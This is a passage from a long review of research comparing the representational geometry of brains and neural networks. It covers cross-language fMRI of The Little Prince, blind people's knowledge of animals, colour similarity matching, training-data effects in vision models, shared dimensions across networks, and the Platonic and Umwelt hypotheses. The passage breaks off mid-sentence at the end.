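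In 2012, Christopher Honey and colleagues separated a story's sound from its meaning by comparing Russian speakers with English speakers who knew no Russian. When both groups heard the story in Russian, their brain activity matched only in the auditory cortex. When each group heard it in its own language, their activity matched in temporal, frontal and medial parietal regions. These results did not show which features of the story the matching responses reflected. Zada, Nastase and colleagues used language models to find out in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*.

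Zada and colleagues first compared three versions of BERT, one trained on English, one on Chinese and one on French, as each processed *The Little Prince* in its own language. For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on half of the story's 1,649 matched sentences and tested it on the other half. The correlation between rotated and actual vectors, minus the correlation for untrained networks, was 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last. English and French generally matched each other better than either matched Chinese.

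These correlations are low, but the test probably understates the agreement. It uses only about 825 sentences to fit a rotation in 768 dimensions, which has almost 300,000 free parameters. Dar matched English text encoders much more closely, using tens of thousands of passages.

The brain data came from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to the whole book during fMRI. For each listener, Zada and colleagues used eight of the book's nine sections to fit an encoding model based on embeddings from that listener's language. They then used the model to predict the response to the ninth section and compared the prediction with the average response of another language group to the same sentences. Before the comparison, they removed variation in the recordings that word rate, syllable rate, loudness or head movement could explain.

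The predictions carried over to the other languages in the superior temporal cortex, frontal and parietal regions, and the medial part of the default-mode network, which is involved in following a narrative. The brain maps of prediction accuracy within and across languages had a correlation of 0.974, so the predictions worked in the same places, though not necessarily equally well. Zada and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy across languages as slight, with significant differences in the early auditory cortex and superior temporal gyrus, which probably process the sounds of a particular language.

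In this test, the encoding model never received text in the second language. An English listener's predicted response may resemble the French listeners' response simply because the two groups respond alike, as Honey's experiment had already shown. In a supplementary test, Zada and colleagues did transfer the model between languages, using multilingual BERT, a single network trained on about 100 languages. They fitted an encoding model to English text and English listeners' responses, then used it to predict Chinese listeners' responses from the Chinese text, with very similar results. However, training one network on many languages puts some pressure on it to represent them alike, so this test provides weaker evidence of independent convergence.

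They also had GPT-4o translate the English text into 55 more languages and used multilingual BERT's embeddings of the translations to predict the listeners' responses. Languages whose embeddings were more similar to those of the listener's own language predicted the responses better, with correlations of 0.869 for English listeners and 0.786 for French ones. German, for example, should work better than Arabic for an English listener. This may be because the model represents distant languages less well, and Zada and colleagues suspect that it favours Indo-European languages, since the Chinese listeners did not show a clear pattern. Even so, the result shows that these embeddings contain more than language-independent content, because all the translations told the same story and should have worked about equally well if only the content mattered.

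Transfer between languages can succeed without involving meaning. Sound embeddings from Whisper, a speech transcription model, predicted activity in the early auditory cortex across languages. English, French and Chinese share 19 speech sounds, and Whisper's later speech layers represented them similarly in all three. Successful transfer in regions beyond the auditory cortex is therefore better evidence of shared meaning than the overall success.

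### Moving a decoder between languages

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, worked in the other direction, from brain activity to text. They combined the *Little Prince* recordings with three other datasets, covering 227 people in total. Their decoder, SemDecoder, converts each person's scans into a common format, then predicts the embeddings of the multilingual language model BLOOM. Like Tang and colleagues' decoder, it uses beam search to produce text. BLOOM supplies the candidate words.

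For the transfer test, the researchers trained the decoder on listeners of one language and used it on listeners of another. The decoder had no training data from the new listeners and could not learn how their responses differed, so it treated each new scan as if it came from each of the original listeners in turn and averaged the results. The researchers matched the two groups' brains by anatomy alone, without functional alignment. In all six directions between English, Chinese and French, the decoded text was closer in meaning to the real text than text generated without brain data was. Decoding also transferred in both directions within six Chinese–English bilinguals.

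This baseline is easy to beat, because it chooses at random among the language model's suggestions. The training and test sections came from the same book, so a decoder could do better just by learning what kind of language the book uses. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test that used a different book. They applied the decoder trained on Chinese listeners to native French speakers who had heard 12 short passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Ninety-seven people heard the passages in French, and 79 of them also heard passages in English. In both languages, the decoder ranked the right passage higher than an untrained network did. Each passage lasted about 18 seconds, so the general topic may have been enough to identify it.

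Guo and colleagues also compared the distances directly. For each listener, they calculated a dissimilarity matrix for 24 sentences from each section of *The Little Prince* and correlated it with the average matrix of another language group. The correlations were positive for every pair of languages, though some of this agreement may arise because long sentences usually stay long in translation. When they compared single directions in the response space, such as abstract to concrete or calm to exciting, they adjusted for sentence length and still found the directions more parallel across languages than expected by chance.

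The distances agreed least in sensory and motor regions and most in association cortex, where the brain combines information from many sources. Across 400 areas, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with position on a standard map that orders the cortex from sensory and motor areas to those furthest removed from them. A decoder restricted to the third of the cortex with the most agreement also transferred better than one restricted to the third with the least. One would expect these results if languages differ mainly in form and association cortex represents what those forms convey.

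But everyone in the *Little Prince* experiments heard a version of the same text, so translation had already matched the content across languages. Zada and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a children's book uses fairly simple language. The experiments therefore show that a change of language preserves much of the geometry when the content stays the same. Testing whether speakers of different languages organise their ideas alike in the first place would require texts that are not translations of one another.

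### Word meanings in 41 languages

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages, using word embeddings trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. The word pairs came from dictionaries, so the study tested whether translations also have the same relations to other words.

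For each word, they found its 100 nearest neighbours among the words with translations. They then correlated the word's similarities to these neighbours with the corresponding similarities in the other language, repeated this starting from the other language, and averaged the two results. For example, English "beautiful" has similarities of 0.55 to "colourful", 0.53 to "love" and 0.51 to "delicate". The corresponding similarities in French are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The correlation over these three neighbours alone is only about 0.16, because "love" is clearly the closest of the three in French but not in English. If all three similarities had been lower by the same amount in French, the correlation would have been 1.

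| Meaning | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned words for numbers, time and close relatives | 0.49–0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Branch, feather | 0.12 |

Even when Thompson and colleagues compared embeddings from two collections of English text, the average alignment was only 0.53. Compared with that, the score for "dog" is quite high, but the scores for "branch" and "feather" are not, although people everywhere can see branches and feathers. Alignment had no significant relationship with how concrete a word was.

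The words that align best across languages belong to tightly structured systems, such as numbers. In a language that counts in tens, the relation between five and ten is nearly fixed. Some Danish number words align less well with other languages because they come from an older system based on twenty. Words with multiple meanings also generally align less well. Hungarian "hét", for example, means both "seven" and "week".

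Thompson and colleagues also found that languages aligned better when their speakers had more similar cultures. They measured cultural similarity using 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how people obtain food and organise marriage. Culture, history and geography together explained about 36 per cent of the variation in alignment between languages. The relationship with culture was strongest for words about food and drink, and weak for words about motion, emotion and thinking.

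Differences between the texts could cause some of this variation, because Wikipedia's editors write about different subjects in different languages. But Thompson and colleagues got similar results with film subtitles and a wider collection of web pages, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. They also compared their scores with bilingual people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations are. The correlation was 0.33 for individual words and 0.60 for averages over semantic domains, such as animals or food, so the scores are more reliable for groups of words than for single words.

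Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, disagree about concreteness. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages, and found that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones. Both teams find that word meanings differ more between languages whose speakers live further apart or have less similar cultures. Lewis et al. also found that meanings varied less within semantic domains than between them. So speakers of two languages might arrange the animals similarly but differ in how they relate animals to food or religion. Koepke and colleagues found the reverse pattern in vision and language models, whose agreement was coarse.

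These results are compatible with the brain experiments. A French and a Chinese listener can respond similarly to a sentence about a feather because both understand it, even if "feather" usually appears in different contexts in their languages.

### What blind people know about animals

People born blind can share a language and a culture with sighted people but have never seen an animal. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, then by skin texture and colour. The researchers made a similarity matrix for each group, in which two animals were more similar the more people had put them in the same pile. They then compared the two groups' matrices, as in RSA.

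| Sorting by | Correlation between the two groups | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The last column measures how consistently sighted people described their piles, and is higher when they used fewer words and agreed on them. Colour was by far the easiest to describe, since nearly everyone called their piles "white", "grey" or "black and white". If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most about colour, but they agreed least about colour.

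Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers. This reasoning works fairly well for shape and texture but badly for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. Even when blind people sorted animals into piles by colour, their piles reflected how closely the animals were related, while sighted people's colour piles did not.

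Blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. About half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said the same of elephants, as one might infer from knowing that they are mammals. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe. Inference led most blind participants to say correctly that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

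Both groups separated birds from sea animals and land mammals. Among the land mammals, only sighted people put gorillas, bears, pandas and sloths in a separate group based on shape. Much of the 0.81 correlation therefore comes from agreement on broad categories.

Later studies found a similar pattern with other methods. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind and sighted people share substantial knowledge but differ in details, most of all about animals. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the two groups agreed less about how similar different birds are than about how similar different places are, such as swamps and bays. Yet both groups' brains had areas specialised for living things. A brain comparison that tested only whether animals and places evoke different responses would miss the disagreement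 about birds.

### Knowing about colour without seeing it

Blind people can have the concept of colour even though the correlation for colour is low. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that blind adults know that red is similar to orange and different from blue. They often don't know which animal has which colour. The arrangement of colours by similarity is a different geometry from the arrangement of animals by colour, so a person can share the first with sighted people without sharing the second.

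*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not rely on colour when sorting them. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) describes research in which people born blind judged, like sighted people, that two bananas are likely to have the same colour, and understood why. On a conceptual role theory, this understanding is evidence that blind and sighted people share much of the meaning of "colour", even though the corresponding geometries differ.

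Sighted people appear to store knowledge of colour in two ways. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang and colleagues compared how the brains of sighted people and people blind from birth or early life represent the colours of objects. Some regions represented these colours only in sighted people. A region in the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe represented them in both groups. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain*, a review of this and similar work, proposes that one system derives knowledge from the senses and another from language.

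If this is right, whether two people share a geometry of colour depends partly on which brain area researchers measure. A blind and a sighted person might match in the anterior temporal lobe but not in areas that depend on visual experience. Averaging over the whole brain would hide this difference. Language models learn from text, so their geometry might resemble that of the language-based system more than that of the visual one, but the experiment did not test this.

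### Matching colours by their similarities alone

Philosophers have long asked whether one person's experience of red could be like another's experience of green. Genji Kawakita, Masafumi Oizumi and colleagues addressed part of this question in *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?* (2025), using people's judgements of how similar 93 colours looked. The colours form 4,278 pairs, too many for one person to judge comfortably, so the researchers divided many people into groups and pooled each group's judgements. They tried to match one group's colours with another's without using the labels.

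Their method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for a table of weights T that minimises

Σ (D(i, j) − E(k, l))² T(i, k) T(j, l)

D and E are the two groups' dissimilarity matrices, and T(i, k) is the weight given to matching colour i in the first group with colour k in the second. If the method matches i with k and j with l, the sum stays small when i and j are about as far apart in the first group as k and l are in the second. The researchers wait until the matching is finished to check whether red was matched with red.

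The matching was accurate between groups of people with typical colour vision, but it failed between those groups and people with atypical colour vision, such as red–green colour blindness. Both kinds of people may have used words like "red" and "green" in everyday life without obvious trouble, so a shared language and culture were not enough to give them the same fine arrangement of colours.

If people's judgements reflect how colours look to them, the successful match rules out a simple swap of red and green between the typical groups, because a swap would change how those colours relate to yellow, blue and other colours. The match does not rule out that two people have entirely different experiences that relate to one another in the same way. The result also applies to groups, so individuals within a group could still differ.

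In a related 2024 study, Kawakita and colleagues collected similarity judgements of the same colours from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's judgements closely matched those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's matched less well. This suggests that a model can reproduce the arrangement of colours without anything like human colour vision. But the model needs a description of each colour. In text, this is usually a code for the amounts of red, green and blue, and a model could derive many of the similarities from these numbers. Deriving similarities from a code is different from having a state that red things cause, which a causal theory would require.

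### Which features text alone can teach

Colour is only one aspect of a concept, and text may teach some aspects better than others. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing ratings from thousands of people. The ratings covered how pleasant or familiar something is, how strongly people experience it through senses such as smell or touch, and how much it involves actions with particular parts of the body.

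The models agreed with people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features and least on motor ones. Models also trained on images agreed with people better on visual features. For example, a text-only model can learn that people find flowers pleasant and give them as presents. It has less evidence for rating how much people experience a flower through smell or handle it with their hands, because people seldom write down what everyone already knows.

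Blind people, like text-only models, cannot learn what animals look like by seeing them, but they can touch, hear and move around in the world. Their knowledge of shape may draw on that experience as well as on language, so their agreement with sighted people does not show that language alone would have been enough.

The boundary is also less clear than the title suggests. Hong and colleagues found the largest gaps between models and people for animacy, emotion and socialness, rather than for perception or movement. They had expected text-trained models to do poorly on social and emotional meaning as well as on the senses. But Xu's team compared the ratings themselves, while Hong's compared what the ratings predicted about brain activity. Xu's team also used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

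### Different concepts in one community

People who share a language and all their senses may still arrange concepts differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Louis Marti, Celeste Kidd and colleagues investigated how many versions of a common concept coexist. They asked people in the United States to compare animals and politicians, for example by judging whether a finch is more similar to a penguin or a whale. Other participants judged features, such as whether penguins are heavy.

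The researchers grouped people by their pattern of answers, using a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance. Because a sample may miss rare versions of a concept, they also used a statistical estimator from ecology, which estimates the number of unseen species from those already observed. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct versions of their concepts. Participants also tended to overestimate how many other people agreed with them.

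The exact number depends on how different two patterns of answers must be to count as separate concepts, a question Fodor and Lepore raised against Churchland. Also, two people who disagree about whether penguins are heavy are usually still talking about the same birds, so a causal theorist would say they differ only in their beliefs.

This variation matters for the other comparisons because many of them use averages. For shape, the blind and sighted groups' matrices correlated at 0.81, but individual sighted people correlated with the sighted group at only 0.60 on average. Some of the difference is noise, since one person's sorting records only whether two animals are in the same pile, and some may come from real differences between people that averaging hides. A model that closely matches the group average may therefore not match any individual as closely.

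### Which parts of the geometry survive

The table summarises how much of the geometry remains when people differ in each respect.

| Difference | What people still had in common | What largely survives | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, with a translated story | Vision and the story's content | Relations among events, especially in association cortex | Some responses to speech sounds |
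| Language, with independent texts | Vision and parts of culture | Relations among words for numbers, time and relatives | Relations of many everyday words, depending on culture |
| Sight | Language, culture and the other senses | Broad groups of animals, and much about shape and texture | Details within groups, and animals' colours |
| Type of colour vision | Language, culture and most of vision | Too little for an unlabelled match | The fine arrangement of colours |
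| Individual concepts | Language, usually the senses and much of culture | Enough to talk about the same things | Similarities and features of common concepts |

In most of the comparisons, people who differ in these ways share broad categories more than details. An important exception is Lewis and colleagues' finding that languages differ more between domains than within them. A culture can evidently change how whole domains relate to one another, so the world alone does not guarantee the broad structure.

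None of the comparisons removes every common source at once. The blind participants learned English from sighted people, and their knowledge of animals reflects what sighted people have said and written. The listeners to *The Little Prince* spoke different languages but lived in a world with the same kinds of animals and families. When one source is missing, people seem to reconstruct part of the geometry from another. The geometry that remains may therefore not depend on any single source, but these comparisons can't show that it would remain if every source were missing.

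## Training data, untrained networks and other species as sources of shared geometry

Researchers can choose everything a neural network learns from, whereas no experiment on people can remove language, culture and sight all at once. They can train the same network design on different kinds of pictures, limit its training text to as many words as a child hears, or test it before any training. If the network still matches the brain after such a change, the match didn't depend on what was changed.

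### The same network with different pictures

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024), Colin Conwell, Jacob Prince and colleagues compared 224 vision models with fMRI responses from the human visual cortex. Ready-made models usually differ in several ways at once, so the researchers looked for groups that differed in only one. Models with very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, as did models with different training goals, such as telling pictures apart or matching them with captions. The choice of training pictures, which the researchers called the visual diet, had the largest and most consistent effect.

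How well a network predicts brain activity depends on more than the number of pictures it was trained on. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compared two architectures across four sets of training pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs, predicted the activity of neurons in the primate visual cortex better than networks trained on 400 million captioned pictures or 3.5 billion pictures from Instagram. The training tasks probably differed too, since learning from captions differs from learning from category labels. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* found that networks trained on varied photographs predicted human brain responses better than networks of the same design trained only on faces.

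*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) separated these influences by training networks from scratch. All were versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels or captions. Three of them had the same design and were trained on 10 million images each. One was trained on ordinary photographs from Instagram, street views and ImageNet, another on satellite images, and the third on fluorescence microscope images of cells. A ridge regression then predicted fMRI responses to everyday photographs from each network's activations.

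Training improved the predictions for all three networks, even the one trained only on images of cells. Edges, textures and gradients occur in all these pictures, and a network that learns to represent them will share some features with the visual cortex. But the network trained on ordinary photographs predicted the brain best in most regions, including V1, where one might have expected any pictures with edges to work equally well.

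The comparison favours the network trained on ordinary photographs, because the test pictures were also everyday photographs, which the other two networks were not trained on. Their lower scores could mean that they organise the visual world differently, or that they process unfamiliar pictures badly. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help to separate these explanations.

Size mattered much less than training. For the largest network, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over voxels, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. Among smaller versions trained on the full collection of 1.7 billion photographs, increasing the parameter count from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised the correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107. These correlations are not corrected for noise, so they are useful for comparing networks but do not show how close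 any network comes to the best possible score.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, by Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, reports a similar levelling-off across more than 600 models and eight sets of brain recordings. More training improves the match at first, then adds little. If networks were still approaching the brain's geometry as they grew, the scores should keep rising until they reached the noise ceiling.

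### As much text as a child hears

Language models usually learn from far more text than any person could read. If they needed all of it to match the brain, they would be reaching that match very differently from a child. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 networks on datasets ranging from one million to one billion words. They treat 100 million words as roughly what a child hears in the first ten years, although some estimates are much lower.

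They tested the networks on the two passage experiments that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed, and divided each correlation by an estimated noise ceiling of 0.32. In a second experiment, they tracked one network as it trained on a larger collection of more than nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Text the network had learned from | Compared with the fully trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| 1 million words, repeated | Significantly worse |
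| 10 million words, repeated | Significantly worse |
| 100 million words, repeated | No significant difference |
| 1 billion words, repeated | No significant difference |
| First 10 million tokens of the larger collection | Significantly worse |
| First 105 million tokens | Significantly worse |
| First billion tokens | No significant difference |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that about as many words as a child hears may be enough. The table supports this only if the network can train on the text repeatedly. The network with 100 million words went through them more than ten times, whereas the one that had gone through about as much text once was still clearly behind. That second network was also early in a long training run, so the comparison isn't exact. These networks were trained on Wikipedia and books, whereas children hear people talk about things they can see and touch.

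The scores may also partly reflect the similarity of neighbouring scans rather than language, because Hosseini and colleagues followed the procedure of the 2021 comparison of 43 models, which let that similarity raise a network's score. This could happen at every stage of training, so it remains uncertain how much text a network needs to match the brain's response to meaning in particular.

### What a network matches before it learns

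An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing about dogs or cars, yet it often predicts brain activity better than chance. Random weighted sums roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, so two similar pictures produce similar activations even in a random network. If both pictures show a bright sky above dark ground, they will produce similar activity in the network and in the early visual cortex because the pictures themselves are similar.

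For language, an untrained network's match to the brain can depend on details that have nothing to do with the brain. Hosseini and colleagues tested two untrained versions of GPT-2 with identical architectures. The version with the usual starting weights predicted fMRI responses well above chance, while the version with all its weights drawn from a single normal distribution scored close to zero. Developers choose the usual starting weights to help a network learn, so the first result doesn't show that the architecture alone makes a network brain-like. Both versions also predicted how long people took to read each word, and the researchers concluded that these reading-time predictions probably had little to do with how the networks represented language.

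In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) used RSA to compare how nine network architectures and human inferior temporal (IT) cortex represent 62 pictures of objects. IT cortex is a late stage of visual processing that responds to whole objects. Trained networks explained 57 per cent more of the variance not due to noise than untrained ones did. Reweighting the networks' features to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124 per cent. After both training and reweighting, all nine architectures did equally well.

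Learning to recognise objects had therefore given the networks many of the right features, but in the wrong proportions. Like the shrunken four-word arrangement, they could hold much the same information as a brain without sharing its geometry.

### Equal scores from different networks

When nearly every trained network matches the brain equally well, either the networks have all found the same representation or the measure can't distinguish them. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 vision models on fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. For comparison, it also measured how well one person's brain responses predicted another's.

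With a fitted linear map, the best models did as well as another person's brain in almost every region, and sometimes better. They did not reach that level with RSA, which compares distances between representations without first reweighting the model's features.

Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter requirement. The visual area V4 in one person resembles V4 in another, but it also resembles neighbouring areas to some degree and distant ones less. They wrote this profile for a region r as

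α(r) = [M(φᵣ, ψ₁), M(φᵣ, ψ₂), …, M(φᵣ, ψₙ)]

where φᵣ is the activity of region r in one person, ψ₁ to ψₙ are the regions of another person, and M is a similarity score such as RSA. A model layer that represents what V4 represents should have the same profile, resembling the other regions about as much as V4 does. These profiles were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models with practically equal scores for a single region could have very different profiles.

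Similar evidence comes from an earlier study, *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021), which used RSA to compare 14 networks with human fMRI responses. Some networks fully captured the early visual representation of real objects, but none fully captured the later stages. For artificial objects, no network fully captured either stage. Architecture and training made little difference to these results. Different networks may therefore differ from people in similar ways.

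### Dimensions that many networks share

If only part of a network's representation matches the brain, one can ask whether other networks have the same part. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, split the activations of several groups of networks into more than 200,000 dimensions. These were principal components, the independent directions in which each layer's responses vary. For each dimension d, they fitted a linear map from every other network in the group and measured how well it predicted d:

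U(d) = median( r(d, 1), r(d, 2), …, r(d, m) )

Here r(d, m) is the correlation between the real values of d and those predicted from network m. If U is near 1, all the networks share the dimension. The researchers measured a dimension's similarity to the brain in the same way, by predicting its values from the fMRI responses of each of the eight NSD participants.

Most dimensions were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the brain, but a small number scored highly both for being shared across networks and for matching the brain. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.65 across networks with different architectures and 0.68 across networks with different tasks. Dimensions with a large variance are easier to predict from any source, and when Chen and Bonner adjusted for this, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.32. Untrained networks also shared dimensions with each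 other, but these matched the brain much less well. In the late layers, these dimensions mostly reflected features such as the direction in which a picture gets brighter.

The shared dimensions in late layers of trained networks grouped pictures by subject, such as people, food, sports and animals. Distances between pictures on these dimensions had an RSA correlation of 0.37 with distances between descriptions of the same pictures, compared with zero for the least shared dimensions. This is evidence that what the networks share is partly conceptual.

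Chen and Bonner then kept only the five or ten most widely shared dimensions of each network. The RSA correlation with the visual cortex hardly fell, and for trained networks it rose slightly. They conclude that a core of universal dimensions underlies the resemblance between networks and brains. The result also implies that RSA is nearly insensitive to the other dimensions. If we remove the vertical coordinate from the original four-word rectangle, dog and wolf become the same point, as do car and truck, but the RSA correlation with the original is still above 0.99.

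In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues selected sentences and pictures that different models represented alike, and others that they represented differently. The models matched brain responses better for the stimuli they represented alike. This is a stronger test than correlating existing scores, because the researchers varied the similarity between models by choosing the stimuli, and measured how the match with the brain changed.

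Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, examined what the shared dimensions represent. They gave 162 models 22,248 pictures from 1,854 object categories and reduced each model's similarities between pictures to 50 dimensions. They then picked 1,059 representative dimensions from the resulting 8,100 and asked people whether the highest-scoring pictures on each had a meaning in common, a visual property, both or neither. People answered "neither" for 78 per cent of the dimensions least shared across models and 4 per cent of those most shared. They found at least some common meaning in 80 per cent of the most shared dimensions.

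How widely a model's dimensions were shared did not depend significantly on its architecture, size, accuracy or number of training pictures. Among networks trained only on indoor scenes, those that learned to classify objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those that learned tasks such as removing noise from a picture. All of these networks scored low compared with the full set.

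Even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64 per cent of the agreement found between repeated analyses of a single model. The shared dimensions also contributed no more to a model's own similarities than the others did. This seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner, whose shared dimensions usually had a large variance, but the two teams divided the representations differently. *Representation Biases* gives a reason not to equate size with importance in either case. Networks often represent some features much more strongly than others because those features are simple or common in the data, and this can bias comparisons with brains.

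In these studies, "universal" means shared within a particular set of networks. Chen and Bonner point out that many networks trained to count the red pixels in a picture would all share a dimension for redness, which would score as universal but have little use. Mahner and colleagues likewise note that their models are mostly designed for tasks that people find useful.

### Monkeys, mice and infants

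Humans share some representation geometry with macaques, which learn without human language. In *Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues showed the same 92 pictures to people during fMRI and to monkeys while recording single neurons. The two species' dissimilarity matrices correlated at about 0.5. In both species, animate and inanimate things formed separate clusters, and faces and bodies formed separate groups within the animate cluster. The distances between individual pictures within a category also partly matched.

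More recently, Mahner and colleagues found that the more widely shared an AI model's dimensions were, the better the model predicted activity in macaque IT cortex, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. When they split each model's dimensions in half by how widely they were shared, the more widely shared half predicted the neurons better.

Conwell, McMahon and colleagues found in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that language models' embeddings of captions can predict how monkeys' visual cortex responds to the captioned pictures. Such embeddings also predict human responses, and some researchers have concluded from this that language shapes the visual cortex. But monkeys don't have language, so a successful prediction can't be evidence that a brain has learned from language. The captions presumably describe regularities in the scenes that both species see.

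A language model's geometry for "dog" and "wolf" may match a monkey's response to dogs and wolves because the animals look alike and appear in similar places. This possibility weakens the common inference from shared geometry to shared meaning. On a conceptual role theory, the monkey would share very little of what the words mean to a person. On a causal theory it might share more, since dogs cause its responses.

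Macaques and people, however, inherited forward-facing eyes, sharp central vision and three types of colour receptor from common ancestors, so they are not independent cases. Mice are more distant relatives. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that fairly shallow networks with low-resolution input matched the mouse visual cortex best, and that training without labels worked much better than training to name objects. For primates, the two kinds of training had worked about equally well. If all visual systems approached one representation, the best model of a monkey's visual system should also be a good candidate for a mouse's.

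Infants have human brains but little experience and no words. In *Visual object categorization in infancy* (2022), Céline Spriet and colleagues showed infants pairs of pictures and treated the difference in looking time as the distance between the pictures. At four months, infants mostly looked at whatever stood out. By ten months, their looking times separated animate from inanimate things, and by 19 months they matched the geometry of much more of the adult visual cortex.

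Brain scans suggest that some of this structure is present earlier. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age* (2026), Cliona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues scanned more than 100 awake two-month-olds and found distinct responses to different categories of object. The two results are compatible, because an infant's brain may distinguish categories that don't yet guide where the infant looks. Neither result shows whether the categories are innate, since two months is long enough to see many faces.

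Raugel and colleagues found that DINOv3 came to match V1 early in training and the prefrontal cortex much later. Regions it matched later tended to expand more between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. They compared the networks only with adult brains, though, so we don't know whether a half-trained network resembles a young child's brain.

### One world or overlapping constraints

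Bosch and colleagues use the name Universality for the view that systems converge because they all model the same world. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is its best-known version. Huh and colleagues cite the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, which says that all happy families are alike. Good representations would likewise be alike, while each bad one would be wrong in its own way. The shared dimensions and the monkey results fit this view well, and the many dimensions peculiar to each network would be noise.

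Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, reject this account of the differences. They argue that a system represents what it can sense and use, given its body, goals, surroundings and supply of energy, and that two systems align to the extent that these constraints overlap. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but it can't see red. Its representation of a flower serves a different purpose from ours, so it isn't a poor version of ours. On this view, differences between systems should be systematic and predictable from these constraints.

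Many differences are systematic. Bosch and colleagues mention the mantis shrimp's 16 kinds of photoreceptor, differences between people in colour vision, and the tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture where people rely on shape. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* reports an experiment on one such difference. People see a mug in the shape of a cow as rather like an animal, but standard networks don't. A network trained to do the same had an RSA correlation of 0.18 with the front part of the human ventral temporal cortex, compared with 0.08 for the standard network and 0.11 for one trained to treat such things as objects. The right training reduced the original mismatch, so it was not random noise.

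The hypothesis also explains why so many networks agree. Bosch and colleagues argue that these networks all have a human-centred Umwelt. People took the photographs, named the categories and designed the architectures, partly by copying the visual cortex. The networks in Chen and Bonner's study differed in architecture and task, but most of their training pictures came from the same kind of source. Chen and Bonner also ran a preliminary test on networks trained on separate collections of faces, places and objects. They still found shared dimensions that matched the brain, but people had taken those pictures too.

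Both sides can explain away unwelcome results. A defender of Universality can say that a bee, or a current network, isn't capable enough to have converged. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not have human representations, which is plausible but impossible to check. They can also attribute any unexpected match to a constraint that the two systems turn out to share, and they allow that a few representations may be universal, such as that of a solid object one can't walk through. To test their hypothesis, researchers would have to measure the overlap in constraints first and then predict how well the systems align.

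### Convergence on what occurs together

*Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, accepts the evidence for convergence but disputes what the networks converge on. Its argument starts from the mathematics that Huh and colleagues use. They consider an idealised network that learns to give similar vectors to things that occur together. When it has learned this perfectly, the similarity of two things a and b is

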